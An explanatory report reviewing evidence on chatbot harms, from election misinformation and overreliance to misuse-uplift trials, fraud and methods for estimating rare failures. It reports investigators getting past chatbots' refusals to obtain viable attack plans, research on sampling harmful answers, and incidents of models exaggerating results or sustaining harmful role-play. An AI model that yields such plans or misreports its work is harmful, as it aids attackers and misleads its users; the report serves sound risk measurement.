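Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit group tested seven chatbots and AI search services on questions about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report on 151,872 answers in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Inaccurate or outdated facts appeared in about 33% of Claude's answers, 25% of Copilot's and 10% of ChatGPT's.

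NPR reported these results in November with replies from two of the companies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit answered that it had got similar results on Claude's website. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a similar response to an earlier test, when Meta, Google and Anthropic all pointed to their consumer chatbots as the better place to look for election safeguards. This is a fair objection to the exact figure for Claude, but other companies build products on the developer interface, and voters use those too.

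The same questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% in English. A missing answer does less damage than a wrong one, but reports sometimes confuse the two. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that asked chatbots to find the congressional district for an address. They found no district in 48% of cases and gave the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so about 41% of all results were right and 11% were wrong. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, although it counts missing answers.

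Neither test followed any voters. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot for election information. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about one in 200 US voters would have received a misleading answer. Some of those voters would have noticed the mistake or already known the right date. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about accuracy.

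### Whether people check fluent answers

A wrong answer does harm only if the reader believes it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

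The sources made the physicians more willing to accept good advice, but apparently bad advice as well. When a physician was initially right, the model was wrong, and none of its sources seemed to support its answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been more plausible to begin with. Some of the overall improvement could also come from looking at the question a second time. A control group that looked again with a textbook, or with nothing, would separate that from the effect of the model.

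People without training in a subject have less knowledge to check an answer against. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm between the medical answers of three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three similarly favorably. The laypeople were mostly young Europeans, and ten is too few to support a firm conclusion. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, one participant explained a decision by saying the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back details to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right.

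*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. Among the chatbot users, 19.4% said they cross-checked the information, a lower rate than for search engines. But only 48.4% said they followed the advice, which was also lower than for search engines. The sample of chatbot users was small, and their behavior was self-reported.

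### Learning and skill

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, warns that reliance on AI may weaken critical thinking. *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online, 2026) calls the findings behind this warning initial. Experiments so far suggest that the effect depends on whether the system does the task for people or helps them do it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in a Turkish high school. Almost a thousand students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written by teachers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while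 students who had received hints did about as well as the books-and-notes group. Students with the ordinary chatbot had often just asked it for the answer.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assistant had not saved a significant amount of time. The quiz came right after a single task, so it measures what people learned that day, not whether they lose skills they already have.

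AI can also help students learn. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with good classroom teaching for 194 Harvard physics students, each of whom used both. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor led them through problems one step at a time without giving them the solutions.

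The best-known evidence on whether people lose existing skills when they use AI comes from image recognition, not language models. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced a system to find growths in the bowel. Working without the system, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the workload may have changed over the same months, so the system did not necessarily cause the drop. A convincing study of language models would randomly assign experienced people to have access or not for several months, then test them all without it.

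### People in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The shares were tiny, but the company had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column of the table assumes the same shares for 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | People a week, 2025 | People a week, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
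| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. If its detector wrongly flagged one harmless user in 2,000, those errors would add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, a third of the figure for suicidal intent. The detector will also miss people who hide how they feel.

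These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About 5% of US adults seriously think about suicide in a given year, according to the government's annual survey, so any service with a billion users will reach many people in crisis. Some of them may get worse because of a chatbot, and others may tell it what they have told nobody else and accept its suggestion to call a helpline. The figures don't distinguish between these outcomes, but they do show that even if bad replies are rare, some will reach vulnerable people. OpenAI estimated that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate for all the people in the table.

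Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

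A death can have many possible causes, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. For example, a distressed teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already withdrawing from other people. But the transcript does record whether the system encouraged self-harm, kept up a sexual role-play with a child or failed to suggest help. A product can be badly designed in these ways even when nobody can prove that it caused a particular death.

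Experiments on loneliness also leave the cause unclear. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the conversation topics and whether people typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Everyone had the chatbot, so the study couldn't compare using it with not using it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. This is evidence of a short-term benefit, but it doesn't show what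 happens to someone who talks to a companion for hours a day over a year.

### Shared errors

Checking one chatbot's answer with another helps less if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

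A second chatbot's opinion is a weaker check when both chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that two chatbots are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and random, they would both be right on 64% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose that half of each chatbot's errors fall on the same questions, and that they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They would both be right on 70% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 6%, so an agreed answer would be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 2%.

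Some of this similarity may arise because a question has one very tempting wrong option that would also fool people, or because the answer key is wrong. A fair comparison would measure how often two people make the same error on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also studied models that screen résumés, where shared errors can do harm even when no model states anything false. If ten employers each reject a good applicant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it always scores her the same way, the chance that they all reject her is one in five.

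Models also give similar answers to questions that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers called time either a river or a weaver. The answers were similar even when the models came from different companies and used settings meant to produce variety.

This sameness carries over into what people write with the models' help. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers who did not know which stories had AI help rated the AI-assisted ones more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. The AI-assisted stories were also more alike, so the collection became less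 varied even though each writer had a good reason to use the model.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues tracked the vocabulary of over 15 million biomedical abstracts. Words that chatbots favor, such as "delves", suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's launch, and the researchers estimated that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Many of the scientists who used the models were probably writing in a second language and found the help useful. A shared vocabulary does little harm in itself, but word counts don't show whether the models only polished the sentences or also influenced what the abstracts claimed.

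## How much does easy access help people who intend harm?

A language model that helps scientists write in a second language is just as useful to swindlers. But swindlers without a language model could still hire a translator, copy an old scam or search the web. Counting the crimes people commit with language models therefore overstates how much harm the models add.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The same definition works for a hosted chatbot, where it requires comparing what a person could do with the chatbot to what the same person could do with a search engine.

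Testing only people who have chatbots doesn't show how much difference the chatbots make. Suppose a test finds that 30 out of 100 would-be fraudsters succeed with a chatbot. If 28 of those 30 would also have succeeded with a search engine, the chatbot added two successful frauds. If only five would have, it added 25.

Trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had. The risk to society also depends on how many people attempt harm and what obstacles they face. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the threat and the existing risk and defenses before estimating how much risk a model adds, then to consider new defenses and state their assumptions. An existing defense such as a spam filter may stop a fraudulent e-mail whether a person or a model wrote it.

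They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable one from fake sexual images of real people, because image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce. The finding about software flaws dates from early 2024, and models have since become far better at hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

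The answer can depend on the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack on paper with either Beam, a new model from the company Reflection, or Kimi K3. The trial tests whether Beam adds risk when Kimi K3 is already available, but it can't show how much either model improves on a search engine. If every new model raises the success rate by 10% relative to the previous one, each release looks nearly harmless, but after ten releases the rate is 2.6 times as high.

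Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. With so few participants and one outlier, it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Two biology trials

Two trials from February 2026 compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. In one, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools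 blocked. They turned off the models' safety filters, so refusals should have affected the result less than they would on a public service.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) had 57 novices answer hard biology questions and do design and coding tasks on a computer. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
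|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Finished all three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks |
| Internet alone | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
| Internet and models | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Over 17% |
| Effect of models | Success rate 0.79 times as high | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

In the laboratory, the groups' results differed by one person, which is not evidence of an effect in either direction (*p* = 0.759). The models clearly helped with the work done on a computer.

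Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of 18%, about 3.6 times as high. Converting the interval in the same way gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3 times. This range barely overlaps the laboratory interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

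The laboratory trial is consistent with a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

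The trial could easily have missed a larger effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The computer-based trial has different weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also answered, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a novice can do well by copying an answer without being able to use it.

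### Why the results differ

Answering a question correctly completes the computer task, but someone working in the laboratory must also choose materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong, often over several days. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text.

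Laboratory participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of general training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

The models' mistakes mattered more than the first analysis suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. In the model group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

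Many of the 56 people who requested the right materials also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from all 56.

The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so their 41% success rate could be too high an estimate for everyone else. If that rate did apply to all 60, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices were no better at laboratory work.

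The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites the two trials as evidence that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The main results fit that interpretation, but some of the apparent failure at physical work came from not making the right choice on a computer.

### Later trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that examined the same question for hacking. The research organization RAND ran the trial for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants worked through simulated attacks, and half of them had AI tools.

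Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, which suggests that the models helped them get started. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, so this trial, unlike the laboratory trial, tested models with safeguards.

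*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, which Amazon ran on one of its models before release. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had the model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

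To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers set this standard beforehand, and only the radiological plans met it.

Experts also rated 19% to 69% of the model's sampled instructions as expert-level or better, depending on the type of weapon. Based on these ratings, researchers without a comparison group might have reported a serious danger in all four areas, but the comparison with public tools confirmed a serious danger in only one.

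Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are predictions about what would work. Amazon was also testing its own product. It changed the model's training and filters after the trial, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when tested again.

### The GAO test

In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO issued *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October and released it to the public in November.

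GAO tested four services once each, randomly assigning two to a scenario involving a homemade bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four initially refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time. Each service then produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO does not say which service produced which plan, and one test of each would be too few to rank them.

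GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could check safely. Its investigators then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that all four plans were viable. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. This is good evidence that the information was realistic, but weaker evidence that an untrained person could have carried out an attack without being caught or making a mistake.

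Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, replied that they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO tested the services in April, and the companies' replies don't show whether the same test would produce different results today.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It sees the danger in speed, because the chatbots combined the information within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a claim about marginal risk, but GAO timed only the chatbots and had no group of investigators try to write the same plans with a search engine. It also notes that the time could vary with the user's experience, and its investigators may be better at this kind of research than most people planning an attack.

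A fair version of the test would give the same scenarios to two groups of people with similar skills, one with a chatbot and one with a search engine. Experts would then grade both sets of plans without knowing who wrote them. If both groups produced viable plans but the chatbot group took ten hours and the search engine group took 200, GAO would have measured the advantage it describes. The test does show that these services don't reliably refuse such requests.

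### Fraud

In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing e-mails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. About 12% of recipients clicked the link in a generic message. The rate was 54% both for messages by human experts and for messages that a language model researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person helped the model.

In this experiment, the model barely improved an expert fraudster's success rate, but it added 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise have sent the generic message. Both could also send many more personalized messages for the same money. With about 25 people per group, the success rates for the model and the experts could each be off by around 20 points, so the experiment can't show that the model was exactly as good as the experts.

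Crime statistics don't yet show a clear change in trend when chatbots became popular. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $3.5 billion in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses grew by about 43% a year in the three years before ChatGPT spread and 27% a year in the two years after. The number of complaints stayed at about 850,000 a year between 2021 and 2024, but the average loss per complaint rose from roughly $8,100 to $19,300. If the main effect of language models had been to increase the number of scams, the number of complaints should have risen too.

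Still, these figures are a poor test. Many victims never report a fraud, and most cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. The pandemic and the growth of cryptocurrency scams also affected the totals. Without language models, losses might have grown even more slowly.

Unlike the FBI, OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, because it has the conversations. In 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they used it to run them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure damage. A gang can use a script from one conversation on thousands of people, while a conversation that identifies a scam may protect only one person. The estimate also leaves out fraudsters who use other companies' models or run an open-weight model themselves.

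### Cybercrime

Companies' reports on the accounts they ban contain the most detailed evidence of criminals using these systems. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands were over $500,000. Anthropic also described North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs at American technology companies. Many of them apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without Claude's help. According to Anthropic, North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers.

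The North Korean case is striking because the existing alternative was years of training. It fits the idea of uplift better than most accounts of misuse, which show that a criminal used a model but not that he needed it. However, Anthropic inferred the workers' abilities from their conversations, and a person who asks for help with every e-mail may be lazy or in a hurry rather than unable to write it.

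In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to the report, but it sometimes hindered the attackers by exaggerating its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

These cases and the RAND trial, in which novices could rarely finish a difficult attack, can both be accurate. A trial estimates how much a typical participant gains, while a threat report describes a handful of the most successful or unusual misusers. The criminals also had more time, could choose weak targets and needed only a few successes, and the state-sponsored hackers were not novices.

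A company chooses which cases to publish, and it has reasons to show that its model is powerful and its staff are vigilant. It sees little of what users do with the output after copying it elsewhere, and nothing of what people do with models on their own computers. The FBI has reported that an open-source AI tool has automated cyber intrusions, according to an ABC News headline. Investigators usually learn of such tools from the damage or from seized equipment, because no provider has a record of the conversations.

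### Influence campaigns

Governments and political groups already paid people to write propaganda before language models existed, so human writing is the natural baseline for judging AI propaganda. Josh Goldstein and colleagues made this comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They showed more than 8,000 Americans either no article, an article from a real foreign propaganda campaign or one that GPT-3 had written on the same subject. Without an article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 47.4% after the original articles and 43.5% after GPT-3's.

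Even a model from 2020 could produce most of the effect of the original propaganda articles. But the people tested answered immediately after reading each article, while ordinary readers may never come across a propaganda site or may see a rebuttal next to it.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using a language model. The model helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The researchers couldn't observe whether the articles changed anyone's vote.

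Being able to produce text easily doesn't guarantee a wide audience. OpenAI's first report on influence campaigns came out in May 2024. In it, the company described five operations that had used its models and concluded that none had meaningfully increased its audience as a result. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks involved in various kinds of misuse and found that they were generally adding AI to old methods to work faster. OpenAI can match its accounts to public posts, but it sees much less of what happens in private messaging groups. Its reports will also miss campaigns that hide well, so the known campaigns may be less skilled than the unknown ones.

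### Is information or execution the bottleneck?

Many researchers think finding instructions isn't the hard part of a serious attack. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that facts about dangerous pathogens were already online, and cited two early trials in which models gave no significant advantage over the internet in planning biological attacks. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The study had at most ten participants, too few for its results to settle the question.

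Legitimate science offers some indirect evidence that physical work limits how much AI helps people who intend harm. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers are trained and can buy what they need openly, so if physical work slows them down, it should slow down a novice working in secret even more. But trained scientists also have less to learn from a chatbot about basic technique than a novice does.

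The opposing argument is that public information is harder to use than it looks. Someone has to find it, recognize which parts are wrong and adapt it when an attempt fails. A search engine can find a manual, but a model can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to change. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices gain a lot from this kind of help. So does the finding that many laboratory participants failed because they used the wrong materials, which better advice could have prevented.

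Part of the disagreement comes from treating all crimes alike. Writing the text is most of the work in producing a fraudulent e-mail or a propaganda article, so a model that writes well does much of that work as well as supplying information. In hacking, an AI agent can carry out steps itself. A physical weapon still requires materials, equipment and practice, and buying the materials and equipment gives shops and police a chance to notice. Observed misuse fits this pattern, with many documented cases of fraud, hacking and propaganda and few of physical attacks.

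There are some reported cases of people seeking a chatbot's help with attacks or weapons. In January 2025 a man blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information that was already public online. ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that Anthropic disclosed an unsuccessful attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with its model's help. None of these cases shows what the people would have done without a chatbot, and a mass shooting requires little technical knowledge.

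How much access helps may also depend on the user's training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology could gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the replies. In the hacking trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more on the easiest attack, but that difference was uncertain. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial calls for studies of expert teams. He expects them to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

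A better laboratory trial could test the two explanations. It would include an internet group, a model group, and a third group given complete and correct instructions from an expert. If most people in the third group still failed, lack of hands-on skill would be the main obstacle, and better chatbots would add little. If they succeeded far more often than the internet group, lack of information would be the main obstacle, and the model group's results would show how much of that information a chatbot can supply. For safety, the trial would again use harmless stand-ins.

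A new trial would also need more people. If 6.6% of the internet group finish the core tasks, as in the 2025 trial, each group would need about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points would take only about 80 per group, roughly the size of the groups in 2025. The METR post puts the 2025 trial's cost at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and proposes a new trial about every six months. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, so any result will describe models that are already a little old.

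Even a clear trial result wouldn't directly measure the real danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On a simple reading, they attribute about a quarter of the current risk to people whose chances of causing an outbreak would rise fivefold, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The rest would come from accidents or from people whom such help doesn't affect.

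Most of the missing evidence on fraud and hacking is in records that already exist. Police could note in each case whether the offender used a model, what they had tried before, and whether the model provided something they lacked. Companies could publish how many accounts they ban for each kind of misuse and how many they check. A sample of ordinary cases would be more useful for estimating marginal risk than another account of the most alarming case.

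## How can rare failures be measured before release?

Police and company records describe harm that has already happened, so before release a developer has only test results, and even a large test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have a 0.997^1000, or about 5%, chance of doing the same. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Over a billion queries, a rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures.

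After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence level takes about three million tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a billion takes about three billion, roughly the number of messages ChatGPT handles in a day.

The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask. Developers often pick questions because earlier models got them wrong, which helps them find faults but not estimate how often those faults will occur in ordinary use.

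### Asking the same question many times

A model samples its answers, so a question it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. A test that asks each question once records only whether that one answer was harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without any trick to get around their refusals. The table shows the share of questions that got a harmful answer.

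| Model | Single answer, always taking the most probable token | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare judging errors could distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the questions even if the tested model never failed. Olmo-3-7B's low figure suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, unless it made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

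Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one given query produces a specified unwanted output. If people send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one produces the output is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Each factor (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one query does not produce the output. Multiplying them (∏) gives the chance that none does. With 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. One query with a probability of 0.63 among 9,999 harmless ones gives the same total. The developer could block that one query, but in the first case blocking any one query would barely lower the total.

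### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Much of the risk often comes from the queries most likely to cause a failure, and a larger set of queries will usually include some that are even more likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probabilities grow with the number of queries in a fairly regular way, so they can use a small set to estimate how likely the worst query in a large set is to cause a failure.

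Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. For many distributions, these points lie close to a straight line, a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers fit this line and extend it.

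Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁴ and the highest is 10⁻³. Between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%, the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. If we extrapolate from those two points, it is multiplied by 0.75 again each time the fraction of queries shrinks by another factor of ten.

| Number of queries | Estimated highest elicitation probability |
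|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

In this example, no test query has more than a one in 1,000 chance of producing the harmful output, but a set of 100,000 queries is forecast to contain one with about a one in 50 chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then used up to 1,000 of them to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

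The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with more test queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the term more than half the time.

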